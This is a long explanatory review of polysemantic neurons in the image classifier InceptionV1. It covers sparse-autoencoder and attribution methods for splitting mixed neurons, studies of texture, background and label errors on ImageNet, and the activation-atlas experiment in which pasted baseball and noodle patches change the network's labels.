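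## Neuron 3b:359 and the splitting of mixed neurons with sparse autoencoders

Neuron 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. It comes much earlier in InceptionV1 than 4e:55 and the dog neurons, but it is useful here because Gorton split its activity into parts. The correction test needs a similar split, which would let someone remove the car response of 4e:55 and keep its cat response.

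### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gorton used sparse autoencoders, small models that learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activity of the layer's neurons at one position in the image, and b is a constant. The direction dᵢ represents feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature. Most features have zero strength at any one position. Each direction has one entry per neuron. If the entry for 3b:359 is 0.5, the feature adds half its strength to that neuron's activity.

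Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The rebuilt activity is x̂, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (Gorton multiplied each strength by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty for free by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.)

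An invented layer of three neurons shows the effect of the penalty. A left curve gives the activity (6, 8, 0) and a right curve gives (6, 0, 8), so neuron 1 responds to both. The autoencoder could rebuild the left curve's activity from the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) at strength 10, or from the neurons' own axes, with (1, 0, 0) at strength 6 and (0, 1, 0) at strength 8. Both are exact, but the single direction has a total strength of 10 and the two axes have 14, so the penalty favours a separate direction for left curves.

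The penalty can also favour a mixture. If both curves appear together, the activity is (12, 8, 8). Representing this with separate left and right directions takes a total strength of 20, but a single direction pointing at (12, 8, 8) takes only about 16.5. A sparse autoencoder may therefore merge two things that often appear together, even if later layers use them separately.

Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers that the Circuits articles studied. The autoencoders had twice as many features as neurons in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. The penalty λ ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Because most positions in an image, such as those on a plain background, produce little activity, Gorton sampled ten positions per image and was more likely to choose those with more activity. This saved computing time, but the autoencoders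 were trained on fewer weak responses.

### What happened to 3b:359

The autoencoder split 3b:359 into three main features. Two of them each respond to a curve in one orientation, and the third still responds to both curves. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the single-curve features rose.

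The rise is the more informative part of this result, because a larger penalty tends to weaken features in general. The rise suggests that the two single-curve features could represent what the double-curve feature represented. Three values of λ are too few to tell whether the double-curve feature would ever disappear.

Gorton also tested curve features with computer-drawn curves of known orientation and radius. Some features matched the curve-detecting neurons described in the Circuits articles, and others responded to orientations that had no corresponding neuron. These tests are better evidence than a person's impression of photographs, though a mixture of two neighbouring curve neurons might also respond to a curve halfway between their preferred orientations.

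Two other neurons gave less clear-cut results. According to Gorton, the Circuits article *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* could not place conv2d1:44 in any of its groups of early neurons. The autoencoder split this neuron into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters (detectors of stripes or edges that tolerate small shifts in position). Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. It seems to split into a general boundary feature and a fur-boundary feature with the same orientation. These two features are closely related, so splitting a neuron with an autoencoder doesn't prove that the neuron was polysemantic.

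Gorton presents all of these as examples and doesn't claim to have shown systematically that they are typical. But the photographs for each feature come from ten levels of activation, which guards against conclusions based only on the strongest responses.

A second limitation is that Gorton's main autoencoder for mixed3b covered only the 5×5 branch, on the assumption that a feature would mostly stay within one branch. A later autoencoder for the whole layer showed that many features spread across several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Gorton still considers the original features valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch can't separate features that overlap across branches.

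### The layers with cats, dogs and cars

Gorton's experiments on later layers were preliminary and covered only how features spread across branches. The spread in mixed4e resembled that in mixed3b, but most features in mixed5b were less concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

Bozoukov covered mixed4a to mixed4e in more detail, with autoencoders trained on whole layers. At each position, these autoencoders keep the 32 largest feature activations and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. With 16 features per neuron, the autoencoder for mixed4e has 13,312 features.

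Many of the features Bozoukov describes respond to animals. Those in the 5×5 branch of mixed4b respond to animals in particular poses or positions in the image, and those in mixed4d and mixed4e are more specific to a species. Bozoukov also removed activity associated with a feature and looked for the largest change in the next layer. One chain found this way goes from animals facing left or right in mixed4b to animal faces in mixed4c, and then to fluffy white fur and dog legs in mixed4d.

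These layers include the neurons discussed earlier, but neither Gorton's paper nor Bozoukov's reports a decomposition of 4e:55 or of the three dog neurons that receive a car signal (4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417). Someone may have published one elsewhere. Bozoukov cites a later post in which Gorton found interpretable features behind polysemantic neurons in mixed5b, whose channels feed the class scores directly.

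Bozoukov's training data might also be poorly suited to the car-and-dog case. It consists of the ten positions with the largest overall activity in each photograph, so it might rarely have included positions showing a small car behind a dog.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

A sparse autoencoder looks at which neurons in a layer are active together. Another approach is to ask what made one neuron fire. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assumed that a polysemantic neuron receives each of its features through a different set of neurons in the layer below. For neuron k and each lower neuron i, they calculated:

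contribution of i = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

A lower neuron's contribution is its activity multiplied by neuron k's sensitivity to it. The method computes these contributions for the 100 images that most activate neuron k, then sorts the resulting lists into two groups. For a new image, it checks which group the image's contributions are closer to. In a ResNet model, the method split one neuron into "hairy dog" and "maze".

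*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) had instead grouped images by the activity of the whole layer. In Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1, this separated a neuron's responses to apples and sports fields. But the number of groups depended on a threshold. A neuron that responds to underwater scenes had a separate direction for scuba divers at one setting but not at another. Whole-layer activity also reflects everything else in the picture, and Dreyer and colleagues found that unrelated aeroplanes and boats affected the grouping for a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Their own groups were more coherent, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images and text.

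For 4e:55, grouping by contributions could help with the response test. If a photograph of a car activates the neuron mainly through wheel and window detectors, the response probably comes from the car and not from something furry inside it. But PURE would only label the response. It leaves the network unchanged, so it gives an investigator no new unit to switch off, and Dreyer and colleagues left correcting models to future work.

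*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to split a neuron into subunits. It groups the contributions, then divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits, with one subunit per group. If no group clearly accounts for a weight, all the subunits share it equally. The subunits always add up to the original neuron's value before its ReLU, so the network's output doesn't change until someone alters a subunit.

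The method currently handles only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, so it can't be applied to 3b:359, which has 5×5 filters. It may work on 4e:55, because the first 256 channels of mixed4e come from its 1×1 branch. Channel 55 is therefore a weighted sum of mixed4d's channels at the same position. Bağcı and colleagues did not apply the method to InceptionV1.

In their comparison on DINOv2, a more recent image model, replacing the model's activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy by between 1.4 and 6.7 percentage points for six of the seven autoencoder designs. The seventh kept the accuracy but separated concepts poorly. On 50,000 photographs, a loss of 1.4 points means at least 700 right answers became wrong before anyone had removed a feature. If a label changes after an intervention, the imperfect reconstruction might therefore be the cause.

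### Scoring how mixed a neuron is

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure polysemanticity instead of relying on someone to notice it. For each channel in two late stages of ResNet-50, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and represented each patch with CLIP. The index multiplies three scores:

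PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

Ŝ measures how cleanly the patches form clusters, Q̂ measures how well the clusters match the images' class labels, and D̂ measures how much better the best text description fits each cluster than the next best. Each score is a comparison with randomised data, and 0.5 means no better than chance. A neuron at chance on all three would have an index of 0.125. The index was higher in the last stage than in the one before it.

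For the Ŝ comparison, Gupta and Kumar randomised the patches by rotating their CLIP representations. Rotation keeps every distance the same, so the rotated points form exactly the same clusters as the originals and can't show how much clustering to expect by chance. The ranking of neurons is also unstable, since using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated only about 0.42 with the original.

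Gupta and Kumar then edited images for ten high-scoring neurons. Replacing the patch that most activated a neuron with another from the same cluster raised the neuron's activation by 0.15 on average, relative to its typical range. Replacing it with a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered the activation. This is a little odd, because a polysemantic neuron should respond strongly to both clusters. Perhaps the patches from the other cluster clashed with their new surroundings. The experiment is relevant to the response test but not the effect test, because it measured the neurons' activations and not the class scores.

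### Are the features the network's own?

An autoencoder can always find some way to rewrite a layer's activity, so finding one doesn't show that the network itself uses those directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, 3,200 of them packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, which like Bozoukov's keeps a fixed number of features, recovered 43%. The missing features were mostly rare, which is a concern for research on errors because training leaves the most room for interference in rare combinations.

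They then trained autoencoders on language models while keeping parts of each autoencoder at or near their random starting values. Descriptions predicted a feature's activity almost as well in these autoencoders as in fully trained ones (0.87 versus 0.90, where 1 is best). Scores were also similar for edits meant to change one fact and leave others alone (0.73 versus 0.72). Good examples and successful edits are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

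The near-random version that did best at editing could still learn to some extent, because its directions could move as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to about 0.55 and the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.57. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than of the method itself.

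They didn't test InceptionV1. In their comparison on CLIP, some trained features looked clearer than random ones, but many were ambiguous. Gorton relied mainly on example photographs and feature visualisations, and didn't compare the results with those from a near-random dictionary, which might produce similar evidence. The curve experiments are stronger evidence, but they need the same comparison. Even a real feature might not influence a given answer. Shi and colleagues point out that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature just because it is easy to describe in words.

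### No misclassified photograph

None of these researchers tried to correct a network's misclassification of a photograph by removing part of a mixed neuron's activity. Bağcı and colleagues came closest when they suppressed subunits for an object, such as a cake, to remove it from a model's caption. But the cake was in the picture, so they removed a correct answer rather than an error.

The response test has only a partial result for 3b:359, as it does for 4e:55. The neuron responds to two kinds of curve, but Gorton didn't present a misclassified photograph on which to try any of the four tests. It would also be harder to start with than 4e:55, because curves appear in photographs of almost every class and so don't suggest particular wrong labels to look for, as cats and cars do.

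## Errors from texture, background and wrong labels

Many of InceptionV1's errors could have causes other than polysemantic neurons, such as misleading textures or backgrounds, wrong labels, and classes that look almost the same. Researchers have studied these causes, but mostly in other networks, so it isn't always clear how far the results apply to InceptionV1.

### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. The best-known one is a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the repainted one "Indian elephant" with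 63.9%.

The full set had 1,200 images with conflicting cues, drawn from 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. All four networks tested had correctly classified the object and texture pictures used to make these images. Ten people also saw each image briefly and chose a category.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
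| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out the many predictions that matched neither the shape nor the texture, so GoogLeNet's predictions matched the texture on fewer than 68.8% of all the images.

The GoogLeNet in this test came from a public collection for the Caffe software library, so it isn't the Circuits model. But the two have essentially the same design, and all four networks tested were biased towards texture. The Circuits model very probably is too, though its percentage may differ.

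The preference for texture seems to come mainly from the training photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs. Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to make a network learn whole shapes. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70% of the validation photographs.

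The strength of the preference also depends on how the images are made. When Geirhos and colleagues filled the outline of one object with the texture of another in a control experiment, the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Images such as a cat with elephant skin don't appear in the validation set, so the experiment can't show how many errors texture causes on natural images.

### The 2025 reassessment

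In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to the method. First, the "texture" in the repainted images also included colours and small shapes, such as pieces of a clock face. Second, the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the image. Third, people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

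They also argued that a network's choice between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much it depends on either one. So they weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

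| | Shape, 3×3 pieces | Shape, 6×6 pieces | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that used only texture should have lost little accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on images shuffled in a 6×6 grid. Burgert and colleagues concluded that networks like this one rely mostly on local shape, the shapes of small parts.

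Their result is good evidence that texture alone isn't enough for these networks. It is weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture, because shuffling was the more severe change. In their measurements with similar settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while shuffling into 6×6 pieces left only about 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that no filter removes a cue completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges, which may themselves confuse a network.

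The two studies are also compatible, since a network may follow texture when texture and shape disagree, yet lose more accuracy when shape is disrupted. A preference for texture matters for errors on photographs with a misleading texture. How much the network relies on a cue matters when that cue is hidden or blurred.

InceptionV1 isn't among the 12 networks in their main comparison. The closest match is probably the standard ResNet-50, since modern training made a large difference. If InceptionV1 also depends on local shape, that fits the Circuits articles, which found neurons in it that respond to parts such as wheels, windows and eyes. A network can misclassify an image because of a wheel as easily as because of a patch of fur, so evidence against texture bias doesn't by itself show that polysemantic neurons cause the errors.

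### Misleading backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, including dog, bird, vehicle and fish. Pasting leaves rough edges that could also cause errors, so they compared two sets of pasted images, one with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class and one with backgrounds from a random class.

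A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the images with the object pasted onto a background from the same class, and 76.3% of those with a background from a random class. Pasting the object and losing the original scene therefore lowered accuracy by nearly 14 percentage points, and changing the background's class lowered it by another 6. Without the same-class images, the whole 20-point drop might have been attributed to misleading backgrounds.

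Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6.0 to 13.6 percentage points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and by 12.6 to 22.0 points across five trained only on the nine broad classes. Backgrounds chosen to mislead a network can cause many more errors. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class.

In ordinary photographs, however, the background helps much more often than it misleads. Xiao and colleagues also sorted the original photographs by how a network classified the whole picture, the object on a random background and the background alone. The network needed the background to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly, whereas few backgrounds caused a misclassification.

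Their main comparison doesn't include InceptionV1. More accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds, and the largest loss among the ImageNet-trained networks was 13.6 points, for a small MobileNet with a top-1 accuracy of 67.9%. InceptionV1 is only slightly more accurate, so its loss might be near the upper end of the range, but this is a guess from accuracy alone. Because the experiment uses only nine broad classes, it also doesn't test whether backgrounds make a network choose the wrong breed of dog.

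Newer networks are still more accurate when they can see an object's surroundings. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) drew boxes around the objects in the validation photographs and tested recent models on the cropped contents. EVA-02, the most accurate of them, was right on 91.4% of the whole photographs but only 80.6% of the crops around the largest object. Volkov and colleagues point out that such models learn from full images, so some of this drop probably comes from the unusual framing.

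*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes removing a background without adding a new scene by placing the object on plain black, plain white or random noise. Using all three is sensible for a single misclassified photograph, because even a plain background might favour some class.

### Wrong and missing labels

ImageNet's labels usually reflect the search query that found a photograph, and that query may not match the most prominent object in it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced new validation-set labels, called Reassessed Labels, and reported that they removed more than half of the labelling mistakes. Each photograph could have several labels. Six networks generated candidate labels, and people checked the photographs for which the networks' labels differed.

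In a more recent and more thorough audit by Volkov and colleagues, seven trained annotators labelled the validation set from scratch, with suggestions from several AI models. They found objects from more than one ImageNet class in 33.3% of the photographs, compared with 14.9% in the 2020 labels. The figure is higher partly because the annotators began by labelling every visible object, however small. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those for the 3.8% of photographs that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

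These faults are in the photographs, so they affect InceptionV1 as much as any other network scored on the original labels. About 6,000 photographs have a wrong label. If InceptionV1's prediction differed from the label for all of them, they would make up about 40% of its errors.

The real share is probably much lower, because a network trained on ImageNet can learn to repeat its labelling mistakes. A rough calculation from Volkov and colleagues' accuracy figures shows that EVA-02 gave the same wrong label as ImageNet on at least 1,300 of the approximately 4,150 mislabelled photographs, excluding those with no valid class. Anyone can find the number for the Circuits model by comparing its answers with the new labels, which are public.

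Some photographs also appear twice in ImageNet with different labels. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found that 797 validation photographs have exact copies in the training set, each under a different label from the validation photograph. A ResNet-50 classified only 26.9% of these photographs correctly. When they removed the copies and retrained it, it classified 40.2% correctly, a gain of about 106 photographs. InceptionV1 probably learned from the same duplicates. This cause of error is unrelated to how neurons represent features, and can be found only by looking at the training set.

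### Near-identical classes

Networks also make real mistakes by confusing classes that most people couldn't tell apart, such as ImageNet's many breeds of dog, or its cornet and French horn classes.

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that ViT-3B, a much larger and newer network, made on 20,000 validation photographs. They used labels that already allowed several right answers, and 676 mistakes remained. After a panel of five had studied them, 298 turned out to be correct or unclear answers, or to involve a problem with the original label. The panel divided the other 378 into four groups:

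| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar classes | 64.0% | A kuvasz labelled as a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog |
| An object outside the 1,000 classes, mistaken for a similar one inside them | 14.3% | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Spurious correlation, where surrounding cues suggest an absent object | 13.8% | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a screen and mouse but no computer |
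| An unusual example of its class | 7.9% | A stove labelled "hamper" |

These shares don't carry over to InceptionV1. ViT-3B gets about a tenth of the photographs wrong (its top-1 accuracy is 89.5%), while InceptionV1 gets about three tenths wrong, so many of InceptionV1's errors must be on photographs that ViT-3B classifies correctly.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to sort errors in a similar way and applied it to 962 networks. It first sets aside answers that a more complete set of labels would accept. These answers account for up to 60% of a network's top-1 errors, and the share is highest in the most accurate networks. Among the remaining errors, confusion between similar classes explains up to 88% for living things and up to 50% for man-made objects. Spurious correlations explain up to 15% of the errors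 on man-made objects in the best networks.

Top-1 accuracy predicted these shares well, whatever the network's design. The 962 networks include older ones such as VGG-11 and SqueezeNet, so the trends should give a rough idea of InceptionV1's errors. They suggest that, compared with modern networks, InceptionV1 has a smaller share of errors explained by missing labels and a larger share that fit none of the program's categories. Peychev and colleagues call the latter "model failures".

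An error is "unexplained" when none of the program's rules match it, which doesn't show that polysemantic neurons caused it. Some of the rules are blunt. For example, the program counts an error as a spurious correlation if the predicted class and a correct class appear together in at least two other photographs. Of the 52 ViT-3B mistakes that the human panel had attributed to spurious correlations, the program put only 7 in that category and left 23 unexplained.

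The categories also describe which classes a network confused, not what inside the network caused the confusion. If 4e:55 made the network label a sports car "tabby", the program would classify the error as a spurious correlation if cats and sports cars had appeared together often enough, and as a model failure otherwise. If a car in the background disturbed the dog neurons enough to make the network predict the wrong breed, the program would record a confusion between similar classes. The audits can therefore rule out many photographs, mainly ones with faulty labels, in a search for errors caused by mixed neurons, but they can't show whether such errors exist among the rest.

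### How one error can have two causes

Texture and background are cues in the photograph, while polysemanticity concerns how neurons respond to them, so the same error can involve both.

Suppose that InceptionV1 labels a photograph of a sports car with a furry seat cover "Persian cat". (The photograph and all the neurons except 4e:55 are invented.) At least four explanations are possible:

- A neuron that detects only fur responds to the seat cover. This is a texture error without any mixing.
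- 4e:55 responds to the headlights and raises the score for "Persian cat". This is an error caused by mixing, and texture plays no part.
- A neuron that responds to both fur and tyre treads responds to the tyres. The misleading cue is a texture, but it misleads the network only because the neuron mixes two textures.
- 4e:55 responds to the seat cover, which looks like a cat's leg. The neuron is polysemantic, but this doesn't matter, because a neuron that detected only cats would have made the same mistake.

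Setting the neuron to zero might restore the label "sports car" in all four cases, so the investigator also has to find out which part of the photograph activated the neuron and whether that part resembles any feature of a Persian cat. Masking the seat cover and then the headlights would distinguish the first and fourth explanations from the second.

### What each cause predicts

The table compares what should happen to an error under each explanation. The predictions are for errors with a single cause, though some errors will have more than one.

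| Cause | Classes confused | Background replaced | Texture of the object changed | One neuron ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture cue | Classes with similar surfaces | Error remains if the texture is on the object | Error disappears | Error may disappear if the neuron detects that texture |
| Context cue | Classes found in similar scenes | Error disappears | Error remains | Error may disappear if the neuron detects that scene |
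| Missing label | Two objects that are both in the picture | Answer changes if the unlabelled object goes too | Depends on which object changes | Answer may switch from one object to the other |
| Wrong label | The wrong label and the object actually shown | Answer remains | Answer remains if the object is still recognisable | Any change is likely to make the answer worse |
| Near-identical classes | Similar breeds, species or objects | Error usually remains | Error may disappear, since markings often separate the classes | Ablating any of several neurons may change the answer, because the margin is often small |
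| Polysemantic neuron | Classes linked only by the neuron's unrelated responses | Error remains if the trigger is on the object | Error remains unless the trigger is a texture | Margin falls, and the error disappears if the response decided it |

The first column is the most useful for choosing photographs. Confusion between a cat and a car is a better candidate for mixing than confusion between two cats, because cats and cars share few visible features. Such a confusion is only a starting point, since the photograph may show both a cat and a car.

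The background and texture columns can lead an investigator to reject the correct explanation if the misleading trigger is in the background or is a texture. Suppose a dog neuron responds to a car parked on the street behind a sheep, and the network labels the sheep as a dog. Replacing the background would correct the label, so the mistake would look like an ordinary context error. To test whether the neuron's response to the car caused the mistake, the investigator could remove only the car, keep the street, and check how much of the change in the margin passed through the dog neuron.

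An edit that removes a suspected cue from a photograph, like an ablation, needs to be compared with a similar edit that keeps the cue. Suppose the network mislabels a car photographed on a street. If pasting the car onto another street corrects the label as often as pasting it onto a beach, the street didn't cause the error.

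## Baseballs, noodles and errors found with activation atlases

An experiment with a baseball comes closest to showing that mixed features make InceptionV1 mislabel images. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They chose a baseball because something like one had appeared on their activation atlas, a map of the activity that separates the two classes.

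### How to make an activation atlas

At each position in an image, the values of all the neurons in a layer form a list of numbers, the activation vector. Carter and colleagues mapped the vectors that occur on real photographs in five steps:

1. They ran a million random ImageNet training photographs through the network and recorded the vector at one random position in each, away from the edges.
2. A program called UMAP laid the vectors out in two dimensions, placing similar ones close together where it could.
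3. They drew a grid over the layout and averaged the vectors within each cell.
4. Feature visualization produced a picture for each average.
5. They estimated how much the vectors in each cell supported each of the 1,000 classes.

The fourth step needs a slightly different target from the usual one, because the picture should reproduce a whole pattern of activity. If v is the cell's average and h is the activity that the generated picture causes, the program maximises:

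(h · v) · cos(h, v)ⁿ

The dot product alone can be large even if the picture strongly excites only a few of the right neurons, while the cosine is higher when the picture excites all of them in the right proportions.

In the fifth step, Carter and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activity by how sensitive the class score was to it, added up the products over the vector, and averaged these totals over the cell. The result is exact for mixed5b but only approximate for earlier layers. They warn that in early layers the estimates are small and the top classes "fairly arbitrary".

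### Why a cell can't identify a neuron

An icon in an atlas represents an average over many photographs and all the neurons in the layer. Carter and colleagues chose this approach because the network rarely uses neurons in isolation. They call the baseball-like pattern a "detector" but do not link it to any particular neuron.

A cell can even look mixed when none of its neurons is. In this invented example, one neuron detects baseball seams, one detects sharks' mouths, and a third detects rows of red marks on white:

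| Position shows | Seam neuron | Mouth neuron | Red-on-white neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Shark's open mouth | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The first two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so UMAP might well place them in the same cell. The picture for that cell could show both stitching and teeth, and the cell could support both "baseball" and "great white shark". But none of these neurons is polysemantic, because the third neuron responds to a single pattern that the two objects share.

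### From the map to an edited photograph

To compare two similar classes, Carter and colleagues kept the activations that strongly affected the classes' scores and arranged them from left to right by how much more they supported one class than the other.

Features that support several classes are normal and usually harmless. In mixed4d, a group of window-like cells supports "fireboat" and, even more strongly, "streetcar", which makes sense because both have windows. The network can still tell the two apart by the water or buildings around them.

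Three comparisons revealed something stranger:

- **Snorkel and scuba diver.** On the scuba side was something round, shiny and metallic that strongly supported "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues suspected that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks.
- **Grey whale and great white shark.** One icon on the shark side resembled both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. A similar icon in mixed5b supported many kinds of ball, with "baseball" first.
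- **Frying pan and wok.** On the wok side was something like noodles, which strongly supported "carbonara".

They then pasted matching pictures into photographs from the first class of each pair. A small baseball changed the network's label from whale to shark, but a larger one changed it to "baseball". The noodles lowered the original class's score less than the other patches did. Carter and colleagues thought this made sense, since the noodle icons were nearer the middle of the map, where activity does less to separate the two classes.

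### How often the patches worked

In a larger test, Carter and colleagues tried sets of ten patches, each including one of the original examples, on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 photographs. When the researchers chose the most effective corner and patch size for each photograph, the rate rose to about 1 in 2.

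Olah and Schubert gave a more specific figure for noodles in a piece for OpenAI, writing that noodles in the corner fooled the network 45% of the time. The figure is probably reliable, because both co-wrote the original article and Schubert did its numerical analysis of the patches. The article's text gives only the two overall rates, which are consistent with the 45% but not enough to confirm it.

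Olah and Schubert added that other patches were often more effective, and some succeeded as often as 93% of the time. They attributed this to "the network overloading certain feature detectors", which sounds much like polysemantic mixing. If the 93% comes from the same test as the overall rate of 2 in 5, some of the other patches must have done much worse. But a high success rate doesn't show that a patch worked through mixed features, because the patches also differed in target class and in how close the original classes were.

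The article's text doesn't give the patches' dimensions either. MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, a copy of a WIRED article, compares the baseball to a postage stamp in one corner. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*, "scuba diver" stayed among the top five answers even when the locomotive was nearly half the size of the image. (VentureBeat describes the original photograph as one of a scuba diver, but Carter and colleagues started with a snorkel photograph.)

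A patch might change the classification simply by hiding evidence for the original class, so Carter and colleagues compared each patch with random noise. This is a sensible control for covering part of the photograph, but it can't show which property of a baseball matters, because noise lacks all of them, including the seam, the round outline and the smooth white surface.

### Why size changes the answer

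The baseball's two effects may look like evidence of a peculiar feature, but simple addition can produce them. Suppose the whale photograph starts with a score of 12 for "grey whale", 11 for "great white shark" and 2 for "baseball". Each unit of patch size adds 2 to the shark score and 6 to the baseball score, and leaves the whale score alone (all of these numbers are invented):

| Patch size | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Answer |
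|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11 | 2 | Grey whale |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 8 | Great white shark |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 14 | Great white shark |
| 3 | 12 | 17 | 20 | Baseball |

The patch always supports "baseball" three times as strongly as "great white shark". "Great white shark" becomes the top label at small patch sizes only because a grey fin in the water had already given that label a high score. On a photograph of a teapot, the same patch would probably never lead InceptionV1 to choose "great white shark".

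This account still depends on the baseball raising the shark score relative to the whale score. A polysemantic neuron could cause this, but so could a pattern that baseballs and sharks share, or several unrelated neurons that each shift the scores slightly towards shark.

### Context, resemblance or mixing

In a Google blog post about the work, Carter (2019) called the baseball case a possible "shortcut" that conflates the ball's red stitching with a great white shark's open mouth. Olah and Schubert distinguished two kinds of problem. The network may rely on a spurious correlation, or it may use the same feature for two classes, which leads to "strange bugs".

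They put the noodles in the first group, as a context cue, because noodles often accompany a wok but don't make a pan a wok. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs included more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. Counting those photographs would be an easy check. If noodles were equally common with both, the context explanation would lose most of its support, and mixing would deserve a closer look. As things stand, a neuron that responds only to noodles would be enough to cause the error.

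The baseball needs a different explanation, since baseballs rarely appear beside sharks. Carter and colleagues cite it, along with the locomotive, as an example of "multi-use" features, which respond to very different concepts that are "nonetheless visually similar". By contrast, Olah and colleagues argued that 4e:55 is polysemantic because cats and cars share no subtler feature. If seams and teeth activate a neuron because both form red-and-white rows, the neuron detects a single visual pattern that both objects share. The cause of the error would then be closer to a texture cue than to polysemantic mixing.

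Three changes to the patch could help separate the explanations:

- Recolour the stitching blue, or turn the ball so that its seam is out of sight. If the shark score stays just as high, the stitching isn't the cause.
- Replace the baseball with another row of red marks on white, such as red laces on a white shoe. If this also raises the shark score, a shared pattern is likely.
- Blend gradually from a seam to a shark's mouth. A neuron that detects their common pattern should respond throughout, whereas a neuron with two separate triggers may respond less in the middle.

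None of these results would settle the matter alone. Laces might fail because they are the wrong size, and a halfway blend might be unlike any image the network was trained on. Together they would be better evidence than the resemblance people see in an icon. Olah acknowledged the risk of being misled in interpretability work, saying "maybe you're fooling yourself" in the article that MacSurfer copied.

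An investigator could also calculate exactly which neurons in mixed5b carry the effect. If Δpₖ is the change in channel k's average activation when the baseball goes in, then:

change in margin = Σₖ [w(shark, k) − w(whale, k)] · Δpₖ

If a few of the 1,024 channels account for most of the change, the next step is to check whether photographs of open-mouthed sharks also activate them. If the change is spread thinly over hundreds of channels, no single polysemantic neuron in that layer explains it, though it could still reflect interference, or mixing in an earlier layer.

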